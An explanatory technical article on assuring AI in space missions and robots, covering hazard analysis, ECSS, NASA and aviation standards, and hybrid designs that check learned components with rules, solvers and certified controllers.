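# Assuring AI in Autonomous Space Missions and Other Safety-Critical Robotic Systems

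## What AI does on spacecraft and why it is hard to assure

Spacecraft, planetary rovers and other remote robots increasingly carry artificial intelligence (AI) that chooses what the machine does next. Some of this AI is made up of planners and rules that programmers wrote by hand. The rest is made up of learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data or trained in simulation. Assurance is the methodical gathering of evidence that such a system will do its job safely and repeatedly. Space makes assurance harder because the AI controls wheels, thrusters and antennas on hardware that nobody can reach to repair.

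A spacecraft, like an aircraft or a car, is a cyber-physical system. Its software moves the vehicle, and the vehicle's motion supplies the software's next input. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls systems safety-critical if their failure can harm their users, the public or the environment, and lists satellite control among them.

### One control loop and the layers above it

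A small satellite may have to keep its camera pointed at a stretch of coast. Gyroscopes measure how the satellite turns, and a star camera measures where it points. An estimator combines these noisy readings into a best guess of the satellite's attitude, or orientation. A controller compares this guess with the desired attitude and computes a torque. Reaction wheels, which are flywheels inside the satellite, supply that torque. When a motor spins a wheel one way, the satellite turns the other way. The sensors then measure the new attitude, and the cycle repeats.

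For rotation about a single axis, a conventional controller can fit on one line:

u = a·e − b·ω

Here u is the torque, e is the pointing error, ω is the rate of rotation, and a and b are numbers the engineer chooses. The first term turns the satellite towards the target, and the second slows its rotation. From this formula and the satellite's mass properties, the engineer can calculate how far the camera will overshoot and how long it will take to settle. A learned controller replaces the formula with a function containing thousands of fitted numbers, so the engineer can no longer do that kind of calculation.

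Slower loops run above this one. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a stack that turns an operator's intent into movement. For the coastal satellite, the mission goal might be to watch a strait for ships. The plan sets which passes to photograph, when to recharge and when to send data home. The path is the series of directions the camera turns through while avoiding the Sun, and low-level control commands the torques. Lower levels report back up the stack so that a planner can revise a task the vehicle cannot complete. *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), compares the levels to a general, a lieutenant and a private, and acknowledges that engineers have not agreed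 on where one level stops.

People still set the goal, but AI has been used at every level below that. In sensing, Begeek's *Yam-9 prouve que l’IA peut fonctionner directement dans l’espace* reports that a network that takes both images and written instructions picked out areas of interest aboard an Earth-observation satellite in April 2026. In planning, SatNews' *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance* (2026) reports that a satellite drew up its schedule on board. In choosing paths, NASA used generative AI to select waypoints for two Mars rover drives in December 2025, though that AI ran on Earth. At the lowest level, *LeLaR* (2025) describes the first flight of a satellite attitude controller trained by trial and error in simulation.

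The risk depends partly on which layer the AI works in. The next control cycle can correct a single bad torque command within moments, but a bad plan can keep a spacecraft doing the wrong thing for hours, even if the controller works perfectly.

### Why decisions move on board

Distance is the most obvious reason to give spacecraft autonomy. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach a Mars rover. A question and its answer therefore take about forty minutes, which is too long for an operator to steer the rover around a rock in real time.

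Close to Earth, the delay is shorter, but contact is brief. *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer et al., 2026) describes experiments on a satellite about 500 kilometres up that circles the planet every 94 minutes. The geometry of such an orbit keeps a satellite above any one ground station's horizon for at most twelve minutes per pass. In that time, it must send down its data over a link with limited bandwidth. An onboard neural network that recognises cloud can save bandwidth by discarding useless images before they are sent.

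The number of satellites adds to the pressure. Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, argues that some constellations are too dense for people to manage through continuous oversight, and points to Starlink's growing reliance on automated collision avoidance. Military operators also worry that an adversary may jam the link or disable the control centre. Mediasat's *Військові США передали керування супутником штучному інтелекту просто на орбіті* (2026), published in Ukraine, reports this motive in its account of a US Air Force trial.

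These are reasons to make decisions at the edge, where the sensing and action happen. They don't by themselves justify a learned component, because a timer or a hand-written rule also works without a ground link. AIAA advises designers to weigh the benefits of machine learning against the difficulty of verifying it. The case for learning is clearest when nobody can write the rule, as in telling a ship from a wave crest.

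### Training a network and running it

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each node multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The nodes are arranged in layers. Each layer feeds the next, and the last gives an output, such as the label "ship" or a wheel torque.

Training means adjusting the weights. In supervised learning, a program compares the network's outputs with labelled examples and changes the weights to shrink the error. Reinforcement learning uses no labelled answers. A simulator plays out an attempt at the task while a reward function scores every step, say with points for staying on target and a penalty for effort. The training program then shifts the weights towards whatever raised the expected total,

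R(1) + R(2) + … + R(T),

where R(t) is the reward at step t and T is the last step. The reward is the designer's attempt to put good behaviour into a number. If it leaves something out, training has no reason to respect it.

Training a usable controller takes thousands to millions of simulated runs, according to Hobbs and colleagues. The simulator therefore has to be simple enough to run fast and detailed enough for what the controller learns to hold on the real machine. A controller that did well in simulation may still fail on hardware because of sensor noise, actuator limits or dynamics that the simulator left out, a problem known as the simulation-to-reality gap. A robotics laboratory can close this gap by letting the robot fall over and trying again, but a satellite operator mostly cannot learn from failures this way.

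Running a trained network, which engineers call inference, takes much less computation than training it. The control networks that Hobbs and colleagues describe typically have two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 nodes, or from about a thousand weights to somewhat over a million. Vision networks can be far larger. Size matters because radiation-hardened flight computers are slow and have little memory. The main computer on the Perseverance rover, for example, runs at 200 megahertz with 256 megabytes of memory.

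Engineers usually freeze a network's weights before launch. A frozen network is deterministic, meaning identical inputs give identical outputs, and the network that flies is the one the engineers tested. Learning in flight removes that assurance because it changes the weights after testing. This is already possible. Lupu and colleagues trained an image network on their satellite's own graphics processor and used it to keep the satellite pointed at the Moon. Hobbs and colleagues' framework does not cover the verification of continuous learning in orbit, which they say will need further techniques.

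### Fault protection and safe mode

Spacecraft had protections against failure long before they had neural networks. Fault detection, isolation and recovery is the conventional onboard software that detects a failure, locates it and responds. If a gyroscope's readings freeze, for example, the software identifies the faulty unit, turns it off and switches to a spare. Interlocks are simpler and prevent two incompatible actions from happening at the same time.

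When the software has no specific remedy, it can put the spacecraft into safe mode, a minimal state that preserves power and communication. The spacecraft turns its solar panels to the Sun, stops its normal work and waits for instructions. This has worked well for uncrewed missions because waiting usually only delays them. But a spacecraft cannot pause during a landing, and one drifting close to another may collide with it while waiting. AIAA rules the strategy out for crewed flight and for contested environments, and Hobbs and colleagues object that safe mode in effect stops the mission.

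Learned components expose a second limit. Traditional fault protection responds to failures that designers predicted by taking predefined actions. A neural network can output a bad command while every sensor, wheel and processor works correctly, so a check for broken parts does not detect the problem.

### Safety, reliability, security and mission success

Engineers use these four words for different things, and a design can satisfy one while failing another. Suppose a servicing spacecraft approaches a satellite to refuel it.

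Safety concerns harm to people, property or the environment. The servicer is unsafe if its AI misjudges the distance, rams the satellite and scatters debris. The National Academies treat safety as a matter of degree. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, and a system counts as safe when its risk is below what society will tolerate in that setting. Reliability concerns whether the machine keeps working over time. A servicer whose vision computer restarts every few hours is unreliable even if it never hits anything. Security concerns deliberate interference, such as an attacker altering what the camera sees so that the network misplaces the docking port. Small changes of this kind have caused an image classifier to label a school bus an ostrich.

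Mission success concerns whether the system completes its task. A refuelling spacecraft that backs away whenever it is uncertain harms nobody, but it fails its mission if it never delivers fuel. Mission success may be the main concern for a deep-space probe, since its mistakes cannot hurt anyone and the worst hazard may be the loss of its data. AIAA holds that such mission-critical systems need much the same level of assurance as safety-critical ones, but with the emphasis on different hazards.

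### Why ordinary verification falls short

Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its specification, and validate it by checking that it suits its intended use. Safety-critical projects usually arrange this work in a V. The team refines requirements into a design and then into code down the left side, then tests the parts and finally the whole system against those requirements up the right side. The method depends on tracing each requirement to the part that fulfils it.

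A learned component breaks that trace. Engineers can require that a network find ships and measure how often it does, but they cannot write down what a ship looks like in every light and sea state, which is why they used learning. They also cannot identify the weights that meet the requirement. AIAA warns that tracing requirements into an AI model may be impossible, and the National Academies note that many established software safeguards assume a specification that machine learning does not have.

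Training data takes the place of the missing specification, but it is hard to tell which inputs the data covers. A network should not be trusted on inputs outside that coverage, yet coverage has no clear meaning for images, because every image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel. A learned component can still work well with little data. Lupu and colleagues describe a small satellite from 2013 whose image classifier reached high accuracy after training on four hand-labelled balloon photographs. But it is hard to know beforehand where such a classifier will stop working, and existing methods are poor at recognising when a new input falls outside what the network has learned.

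Machine-learning error rates are also far higher than the failure rates that safety standards allow. The National Academies compared an error rate of 5 per cent, which is excellent on a standard image-recognition test, with the rates below one in a billion allowed for critical subsystems. The comparison is loose, since a mislabelled picture is not a failed subsystem, and a system that checks many pictures against other sensors can be much more accurate than any single guess. Even so, the gap is too large for more training alone to close.

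A frozen network is hard to assure even though it is deterministic. It always gives the same output for the same input, but a slightly different input may produce a drastically different command, so success in one state is weak evidence of success in a similar one. Engineers can quote a mean time between failures for a pump because pumps wear out at measurable rates, but a frozen network does not wear out. AIAA doubts that failure probability is the right measure for such systems and accepts that there may be no general substitute.

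Then there is the loop. Write x(t) for the state of the spacecraft at step t and u(t) for the command. Physics gives the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

The controller computes u(t+1) from a measurement of that new state, and so on. Hobbs and colleagues observe that traditional spacecraft testing often feeds the software recorded data and checks that the code runs properly on the flight computer. In flight, a bad command alters every later state, but in such a test it has no effect on the next measurement, which is already recorded. A controller can therefore stay close to the recorded commands at each step of a replay and still, in flight, drift into conditions absent from both the recording and its training. Only a closed-loop test, in which the simulated spacecraft responds to each command, can reveal this drift.

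### The trust gap

Engineers have tested AI-enabled spacecraft too little to trust them, and without that trust, operators give them few chances to be tested. Hobbs and colleagues call this deadlock a "trust gap". Aviation can narrow such a gap because its fleets fly several times a day. Most exploration spacecraft are one of a kind and built for places nobody has visited, and engineers have only a small sample from which to learn about their hazards.

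Lupu and colleagues list fourteen missions with onboard AI, launched between 1998 and January 2025. Most process images or other data, and only two entries mention spacecraft control among the capabilities. By late 2026, learned controllers had also pointed small satellites in low Earth orbit during short trials. Hobbs and colleagues suggest why attitude control came first. It involves three degrees of freedom instead of the six in full motion, and a mistake puts power and communication at risk in ways that operators can manage. A mistaken thruster command can waste fuel that nobody will replace or cause a collision.

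Specialists still regard assuring AI on spacecraft as an open problem. The programme for *Too Distant, Too Uncertain, Too Unforgiving*, an October 2026 short course at Caltech's Keck Institute for Space Studies, included a talk by Issa Nesnas of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory on the limits of current verification and validation and the difficulty of assuring more intelligent systems.

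## Defining the AI's job, its hazards and the standards that apply

Engineers can judge a learned component only against a written statement of what it must do and what harm it must not cause. The team should write that statement before collecting data or choosing a network. In it, the team defines the AI's function and the conditions in which it may act, lists the ways the function could cause harm, rates the severity of each harm, and writes a checkable requirement for each.

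The refuelling servicer illustrates this, with invented details and numbers. It approaches an uncrewed satellite. A neural network finds the satellite's docking port in camera images, and a conventional controller steers the servicer's probe towards the port.

### The function and the operating domain

The network's function should be stated as "measure the sideways distance between the probe and the port ten times a second over the last 20 metres, and send it to the controller". This is better than "help the servicer dock", because no test could show that the network had failed at that. It also makes clear that the network does not fire thrusters or decide whether to dock.

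The operating domain is the stated range of conditions in which the AI may act. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) describes it as a range of values for each measurable condition and a list of valid values for the others. ECSS is the European Cooperation for Space Standardization, through which the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry write common standards. For the docking aid, the domain might be a distance of 20 metres or less, the Sun at least 30 degrees from the camera's line of sight, a target turning more slowly than a tenth of a degree per second, and one known model of satellite.

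The training and test data must cover this whole domain, including combinations of extremes such as the lowest permitted Sun angle at the shortest distance. In flight, the spacecraft must also detect when it is about to leave the domain. It can calculate the Sun's angle from its own attitude, but it has no sensor to detect loose insulation around the port. The team must treat any condition that nothing on board can measure as an assumption and ask what happens if it is false.

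Staying inside the domain does not guarantee the performance measured in tests. ECSS warns that a network performs worse if the mission spends more time in conditions that the network handles poorly. Suppose a network makes errors on 1 per cent of sunlit images and 10 per cent of shadowed ones. A test set with one shadowed image in ten gives an error rate of 1.9 per cent. If half the images in flight are shadowed, the rate is 5.5 per cent, although every image lies within the domain.

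### Two ways of finding hazards

In a failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), the team lists the ways each part can fail and traces the effect of each failure on neighbouring parts and then on the whole spacecraft. The team then ranks the failures by criticality, which combines severity with probability.

ECSS provides a checklist of failure modes for learned components. The function may not run, may give a wrong result or may run at the wrong time. There may be too much or too little data going in or out, or the data may be incorrect, out of range or of the wrong type. For the docking aid, one row might list a network output that places the port 30 centimetres left of its true position, causing the controller to steer the probe off centre and into a solar panel. The team can write this row before anyone designs the network, because it depends only on the network's function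 and connections.

The probability estimate is the weak part of an FMECA for a learned component, because a frozen network has no wear-out rate to look up. ECSS recommends at least an FMEA, which is the same analysis without the criticality ranking.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines the commands that control a system. The team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws the control structure, which shows who or what commands each part and what feedback comes back. For every command, the team asks whether harm could follow if the command is missing, is given in the wrong situation, comes too early, too late or out of order, or stops too soon or lasts too long. Finally, the team works out how each dangerous case could arise, for instance because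 a controller has outdated information.

Suppose the docking aid has a guard that orders a retreat when the network's measurement looks wrong. In an STPA, the team asks when a retreat would be dangerous. One such time is just after the latch closes, when reversing could tear the docking mechanism apart. The team could easily miss this hazard in an FMECA, because it can occur without any part failing. The team therefore adds a rule that blocks the retreat once the latch sensor reports a capture.

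That rule creates the kind of weakness FMECA is good at finding. If the latch sensor sticks at "captured", the servicer loses its guard during the approach. STPA can also lead a team to this failure, but it does not require the team to examine every part, and it gives no probabilities. An AI that moves hardware needs both kinds of analysis. Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* describes a similar practice in civil aviation, with one process to identify hazards and another to identify failure modes.

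### Severity and criticality

ECSS rates consequences on four levels of severity and uses these levels to assign the software a criticality category. Category A requires the most rigorous work and category D the least. The category also depends on whether a backup could prevent the harm. ECSS calls such a backup a compensating provision, and it can be hardware, other software or an operating procedure.

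| Worst consequence | Software without a backup | Software with a backup | Any software in the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of life | A | B | A |
| Critical, such as loss of the mission or major damage to another spacecraft | B | C | B |
| Major mission degradation | C | D | C |
| Minor mission degradation | D | – | – |

A collision with the uncrewed satellite would cause major damage to another spacecraft, so the hazard is critical. The docking network is category B on its own. If a guard backs it up, the network is category C and the guard's software is category B. The stricter requirements then apply to the guard, which can be simple enough for conventional verification. At a crewed station, a collision could kill people, so the guard would be category A and the network category B. Without a guard, the network would be category A, which the ECSS handbook excludes.

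Severity can also depend on the direction of an error. ECSS gives the example of a lunar lander whose AI estimates the distance to the surface to time its braking burn. The lander crashes if the burn comes too late, but if it comes too early, the lander wastes fuel and may still land. A requirement on the average error would not distinguish between these two mistakes.

### From a hazard to numbers

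The hazard for the docking aid is that the probe arrives too far off centre and hits the solar panel. Suppose the latch can capture a probe that arrives within 5 centimetres of the centre. Between 5 and 20 centimetres, the probe touches a padded rim and the servicer can back away and try again. Beyond 20 centimetres, the probe hits the panel. Mission success therefore requires an offset of no more than 5 centimetres, while safety requires no more than 20.

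Other parts use up some of this allowance. The camera's mounting may add 1 centimetre of error and the controller 2, so the network's error can be at most 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 centimetres for a successful docking.

A laser sensor with a conventional algorithm measures the same distance to within 5 centimetres, which is too coarse for latching but accurate enough to detect a dangerous error. The guard triggers a retreat if the network and laser measurements differ by more than 10 centimetres. If the laser is accurate to within 5 centimetres, any network error above 15 centimetres triggers the guard. The servicer may drift another 2 centimetres sideways before the retreat takes effect. The worst offset is then 15 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 20 centimetres, which is the safety limit. A network that stays within its 2-centimetre error limit can differ from the laser by at most 7 centimetres, so the guard does not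 interrupt good approaches.

The team must also decide how often the network may be dangerously wrong. Suppose the project accepts at most one unsafe contact in 10,000 dockings:

P(unsafe contact) = P(network error above 15 cm) × P(guard fails to stop it, given that error)

If the guard misses one dangerous error in 100, the network can be allowed one such error in every 100 approaches, rather than the one in 10,000 allowed without a guard. This difference affects whether the team can test the requirement. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that an event happens in fewer than one trial in n takes about 3n trials without the event. The team would therefore need about 300 simulated approaches to test the network if there is a guard and 30,000 if there isn't, all drawn at random from the conditions the mission will meet. Testing the guard would take about 300 more trials, each with a dangerous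 error.

The words "given that error" matter because low sunlight might blind the camera and the laser together. If shared causes like this make the guard miss one dangerous error in ten, the risk rises to one in 1,000, ten times the limit.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Network | Within the operating domain, an error of at most 2 cm in 95 of 100 approaches, and above 15 cm in no more than one of 100 |
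| Laser sensor | An error of at most 5 cm |
| Guard | A retreat if the measurements differ by more than 10 cm or either is missing, stopping at least 99 of 100 dangerous network errors |
| Controller and thrusters | A steering error of at most 2 cm, and at most 2 cm of sideways drift before a retreat takes effect |
| Flight rules | No approach with the Sun less than 30 degrees from the camera's line of sight |

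Most of these requirements apply to parts other than the network. Goodloe recommends this approach where engineers cannot write a precise specification for the learned component. Anyone can check, for example, whether the guard triggers a retreat when the disagreement is 10 centimetres.

### Advising operators and firing thrusters

An AI that only advises people needs different evidence. *Product Assurance for AI-based Telemetry Health Monitoring of Safety-Critical Space Robotics* (Gasperski, Diemert and colleagues, 2025) describes a project by the robotics company MDA Space and the consultancy Critical Systems Labs. The project's AI runs on the ground and searches a space robot's telemetry, the measurements the robot sends back, for signs of failure. Rule-based software and human operators examine the same data, and the operators decide what to do.

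A fault monitor cannot move the robot, so the team mainly needs to know how many faults it misses, how many false alarms it raises and how operators respond to it. A network that fires thrusters needs closed-loop tests, strict timing limits and a guard that reacts faster than a person could, because a wrong command would move the robot before anyone on the ground knew about it.

Advisory AI can still contribute to an accident. Under the ECSS rules, an operating procedure counts as a backup, so the operators' own review of the telemetry can lower the monitor's criticality category. The lower category is reasonable only while they keep reviewing the telemetry carefully. Gasperski and colleagues identify complacency as a risk, because operators may come to trust the AI to watch for them. That would weaken the review on which the lower category depends.

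### Whether the AI leaves the system riskier

Gasperski and colleagues adopt the principle that AI monitoring should reduce safety risk compared with the same system without it. A weaker version requires only that the risk does not rise. Either way, the team has to compare the complete systems, including the people, because a good detector can still make the whole system less safe.

Suppose operators working alone miss 10 per cent of anomalies, and the AI misses 20 per cent. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.20 = 2 per cent of anomalies. If the operators relax and miss 40 per cent, the combined figure rises to 8 per cent, still better than the operators' original 10 per cent. At 50 per cent, the AI no longer helps, and if the operators stop looking, the system misses 20 per cent, twice as many as without the AI. Assuming independence is optimistic, since a faint anomaly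 may escape both.

False alarms matter as well, because stopping a robot halfway through a manoeuvre can be dangerous. In the MDA Space project's preliminary tests, the better models detected at least 95 per cent of anomalies on average. But the published percentages imply that nearly all of these test cases contained an anomaly, so the tests provide little evidence about false alarms. In a more informative test, the researchers took normal events that a model had classified correctly and shifted their timing by one second, which should have made no difference. The models failed 30 of 150 such tests. These results do not yet show that the monitor meets the principle.

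The principle also needs a baseline. If no servicer has docked with this kind of satellite before, the team has no earlier system to compare with. It can instead use the best conventional design as its baseline, or set an absolute limit, as in the docking example. The team should compare each level of severity separately, because otherwise a large drop in minor faults could hide a small rise in collisions.

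### What the space standards ask

The first issue of the ECSS handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, is dated 15 November 2024. It provides only guidance. The requirements are in the ECSS standards, chiefly ECSS-E-ST-40 for software engineering and ECSS-Q-ST-80 for software product assurance. ECSS advises teams to apply these standards as far as possible and omit only the activities that machine learning makes impossible. It acknowledges that the software quality requirements suit deterministic control algorithms but not learning systems, and that each project has to define its own standards for AI.

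The handbook concentrates on supervised learning and on unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. Reinforcement learning, the method behind some satellite attitude controllers, is not its focus. Nor does it set a general pass mark for safety. The closest it comes is a rule of thumb about the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of real events the AI detects):

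F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ECSS treats an F1 score above 0.9 as very good, but says the acceptable level depends on the application. A monitor with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.85 scores 0.91, yet it misses 15 per cent of real faults. A good score therefore cannot replace a requirement derived from a hazard.

NPR 7150.2 sets NASA's software engineering requirements. NASA-STD-8739.8 covers software assurance and software safety, and it replaced the older safety standard, NASA-STD-8719.13. Revision D of NPR 7150.2 and revision B of NASA-STD-8739.8 both date from 2022, and a project should confirm which revisions its contract or plan specifies. NASA's software class letters also have different meanings from Europe's. NASA uses Class A for crewed spacecraft software and Class B for uncrewed spacecraft software, regardless of the harm a particular function could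 cause.

Gasperski and colleagues concluded in 2025 that NPR 7150.2, the ECSS software standards and the older NASA safety standard do not account for machine learning. A project that uses a neural network must still follow them, but following them may prove little. NPR 7150.2, like the aviation guidance DO-178C, requires tests of safety-critical code to exercise every outcome of every decision. This works well for hand-written logic. A neural network's code is mostly multiplication and addition, with few decisions, so tests can cover them all without showing whether the network recognises a docking port. Goodloe likewise finds that coverage of a neural network is easy to achieve and not very meaningful.

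### What aviation adds

Aviation rules do not bind spacecraft, but aviation regulators have done more work on learned components, and space teams can borrow from it. Most of that work was still in draft in October 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published technical guidance on AI in a series of concept papers. Issue 02 covered AI that assists people or works alongside them. EASA (2026) then proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, hand-written symbolic AI and operations in which the human is remote or absent. Those operations are the closest to a spacecraft out of contact. Comments closed on 12 August 2026, and EASA still has to consolidate the text.

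EASA is also writing binding rules. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act mostly leaves civil aviation to the sector's own legislation. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it expects to maintain the current level of safety. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to each area of aviation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that by September 2026, comments on the first proposal had closed, but EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

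The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes AI that engineers freeze before use from AI that continues to learn in service, but it does not set certification criteria. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on research from 2021 to 2024, still recommended developing AI-specific standards and certification processes.

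Both industries are waiting for ARP6983/ED-324, a standard that the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are developing jointly. It is meant to cover how to develop and assure aircraft systems that contain machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The title has also softened, from a "process standard" in the consultation to "considerations" on the current list.

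This guidance is less settled than some descriptions suggest. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) present their company's system, which checks learned models' proposals against validated physics and fixed rules. They claim in the abstract that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires this pattern". In the paper, however, they list a gap assessment, a proposed rule, a policy memorandum, concept papers, roadmaps and an unfinished standard, and concede that these do not form a single certification regime. The documents may well favour independent checks, but a team cannot cite a draft as a requirement it has met.

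The gap is widest for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, although such controllers have already flown on satellites. EASA's guidance on the method is still a draft, and EUROCAE does not expect its analysis of what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning until June 2027. For now, a team building such a controller has to agree with the customer or authority on its hazards, numerical limits and acceptable evidence before training begins.

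## Choosing a hybrid design that engineers can inspect

Once a team has set numerical limits for a function, it has to decide how much of that function a network should perform. Few tasks need a network to handle every step from the camera to the thrusters. Most teams can use hybrid AI, which combines learned components with rules, planners, physical models or conventional control. Engineers can sometimes prove properties of a small network, but they mostly have to rely on testing. A good design therefore limits how much the network does and puts a component that engineers can check between the network's output and the hardware. Teams can do this in five main ways.

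### Learned perception with rule-based decisions

In a hybrid design, a network turns sensor data into a short description of the scene, and hand-written rules determine how the system responds. On the refuelling servicer, the network uses a camera image to locate the port, for example 3 metres ahead and 4 centimetres to the left. A rule compares the offset with its limit, and a conventional controller steers. Researchers call such a description a symbolic world model. It lists objects, their positions and the relations between them in terms that a person or a program can check.

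*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda built on this split. It starts from the observation that safety requirements concern objects and distances, while a network works on pixels. A rule such as "stop if anything is within a metre of the arm" can't be applied until something has converted the pixels into objects. After that conversion, engineers can test the rule with conventional methods, or prove that it never permits a forbidden command.

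The agenda also calls for a written contract between the network and the rules. The contract specifies the units, the coordinate system and the list of object types. It also states the network's operating domain and the requirements its output should meet there, such as an error limit and a response time. When those conditions aren't met, the contract requires the network's software to output "unknown" so that it doesn't pass a guess to the rules as fact.

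*Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the output should also include the age of the observation. If the port drifts at 2 centimetres a second, a half-second-old measurement is wrong by a centimetre. The paper describes a system for tracking a target spacecraft in which a network takes measurements from each image. A Kalman filter, a conventional estimator, combines these measurements with orbital physics and predicts the target's motion between images. Researchers tested the system on synthetic and laboratory image sequences of a target whose shape they knew.

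This design makes the decisions easy to assure, but the perception is still as hard to assure as before. If the network gets the port's location wrong, the rules will steer the probe to the wrong spot even if they are correct.

### Learned proposals that a solver makes feasible

A neural network can instead give a conventional solver a starting solution, which the solver corrects before the robot moves. *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station* (Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone, 2025) reports a test of this in orbit on Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot 30 centimetres wide that flies inside the station.

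To move Astrobee, software has to find a series of forces and turning moments, u(0) to u(N), that takes it from its current state to a goal with the least effort:

minimise the sum of u(t)ᵀ R u(t) over all steps t

R is a table of weights. The solution must obey the equations of motion, stay within limits on speed and force, and keep a minimum distance from obstacles. Rotation and obstacles make the problem non-convex, so a solver that only makes step-by-step improvements may not reach the best answer.

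The team's solver, GuSTO, starts from a guessed trajectory and replaces the difficult equations with simpler ones that are accurate near that guess. It solves the simpler problem, checks how accurate the approximation was, and uses an acceptable answer as the next guess. It limits how far the trajectory can move in each round to keep the approximation accurate. If the penalty for broken constraints has to exceed a set maximum, the solver stops and returns a failure.

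The usual first guess for the trajectory is a straight line. Banerjee and colleagues used a neural network's prediction instead, which is known as a warm start. They ran GuSTO on about 13,000 simulated problems and trained the network to reproduce its solutions. The network takes 20 numbers describing the start, the goal and an obstacle, and outputs 76 coefficients for curves that describe the whole trajectory. It has three hidden layers and roughly 288,000 weights.

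The team first tested the software on a robot floating on air over a granite table at NASA's Ames Research Center, and then on the station on 13 February 2025. On the station, the warm start reduced the number of solver rounds by 60 per cent in problems with rotation and by 50 per cent in problems with obstacles like those in the training data. These flight results come from one session in a cabin with people nearby.

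This design helps with assurance because the solver still enforces the constraints, so a bad guess should cause delay but not compromise safety. Operators can also lower the speed limit in the solver without retraining the network. Banerjee and colleagues point out that a controller trained purely by trial and error has no such setting.

But the solver guarantees only what its equations describe. It treats Astrobee as a sphere and obstacles as boxes, and it checks clearance only at separate moments, so engineers need enough margin to cover the motion in between. It also relies on an estimate of the robot's position. Even if guesses help on average, an unusual one could make the solver slow or lead it to a poor route, so the flight software needs a deadline and a safe action to take if the solver misses it, such as holding position.

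### A learned planner under a symbolic supervisor

When no solver can compute the right answer, a learned planner can propose an action, and a supervisor can check it against explicit rules. For example, the planner on a servicing spacecraft might propose starting the approach now. The supervisor checks the battery charge, the Sun angle and the state of the latch, then allows the action, rejects it or orders a fallback. The supervisor is similar to a guard on low-level commands, but it checks whole actions, so its rules can refer to mission conditions.

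Engineers can test each rule separately and replace the planner without rewriting the rules, but they can't assume the rules cover every danger. For example, in Grosvenor and colleagues' simulations of aircraft teams, the rules rejected any tactic that lacked enough active aircraft or radio links, but no rule covered the distance between aircraft. The controller instead penalized closeness, and it could trade that penalty against reaching the objective.

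Further training raised the success rate in simulation from 56.1 to 69.5 per cent, but the share of runs with a collision also rose, from 2.1 to 3.9 per cent. The company acknowledges that separation needs to become a hard, independently checked limit. A team can look for this mistake early by identifying the rule that blocks each hazard in its analysis. If the only protection against a hazard is a term in a cost or reward function, the supervisor does not cover that hazard.

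### AI used only at design time

AI can also help find a controller without being part of the flight system. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) used language models to propose the numbers in a short control formula, and only the formula would run in flight.

For docking, the formula is u = Kz. Here z holds two positions and two velocities relative to the target, and K is a table of eight numbers that converts them into two thrusts. Each proposal also includes a certificate, a function V(z) = zᵀPz that measures how far the spacecraft is from being docked and at rest. A checker has to confirm that

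V(z(t+1)) ≤ ρ × V(z(t)), with ρ less than 1

After n steps, V is at most ρⁿ times its starting value, so the spacecraft must close in on the target. The checker also confirms that every state with V below a certain level obeys the speed limit. These states form a safe set. Since V never grows, a spacecraft that starts in the set stays in it and keeps to the speed limit. In a typical design, ρ was 0.772, which guarantees that a spacecraft starting a little over a metre away arrives within 38 one-second steps.

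The search keeps the best designs, alters them and checks the results again. One experiment tested whether the checking has to happen during this search. The researchers altered designs at random, without a language model, and ranked them by simulated performance over 20 runs. When they reserved half the places among the surviving designs for certified ones, 515 of 10,120 new designs were certified, compared with none without that rule. They then looked for new certificates for 9,399 controllers from the search without the rule, all of which had passed a basic stability screen, and found two.

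The other controllers may be safe, since failing to find a proof doesn't show that a controller is dangerous. But a team that will need a proof should look for provable designs from the start.

The case for using language models is weaker. Over 20 runs, designs from the two best models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, had median guaranteed docking times of 38.5 and 38 steps, compared with 52 for the best standard method. The researchers then built a conventional optimiser that chose the certificate to suit the goal. It reached 40 steps, with no detectable difference from either model. For attitude control, a hand-tuned formula's guaranteed region included pointing errors of up to 126.9 degrees, more than the median for any search method, although the researchers deliberately started the searches from weak designs.

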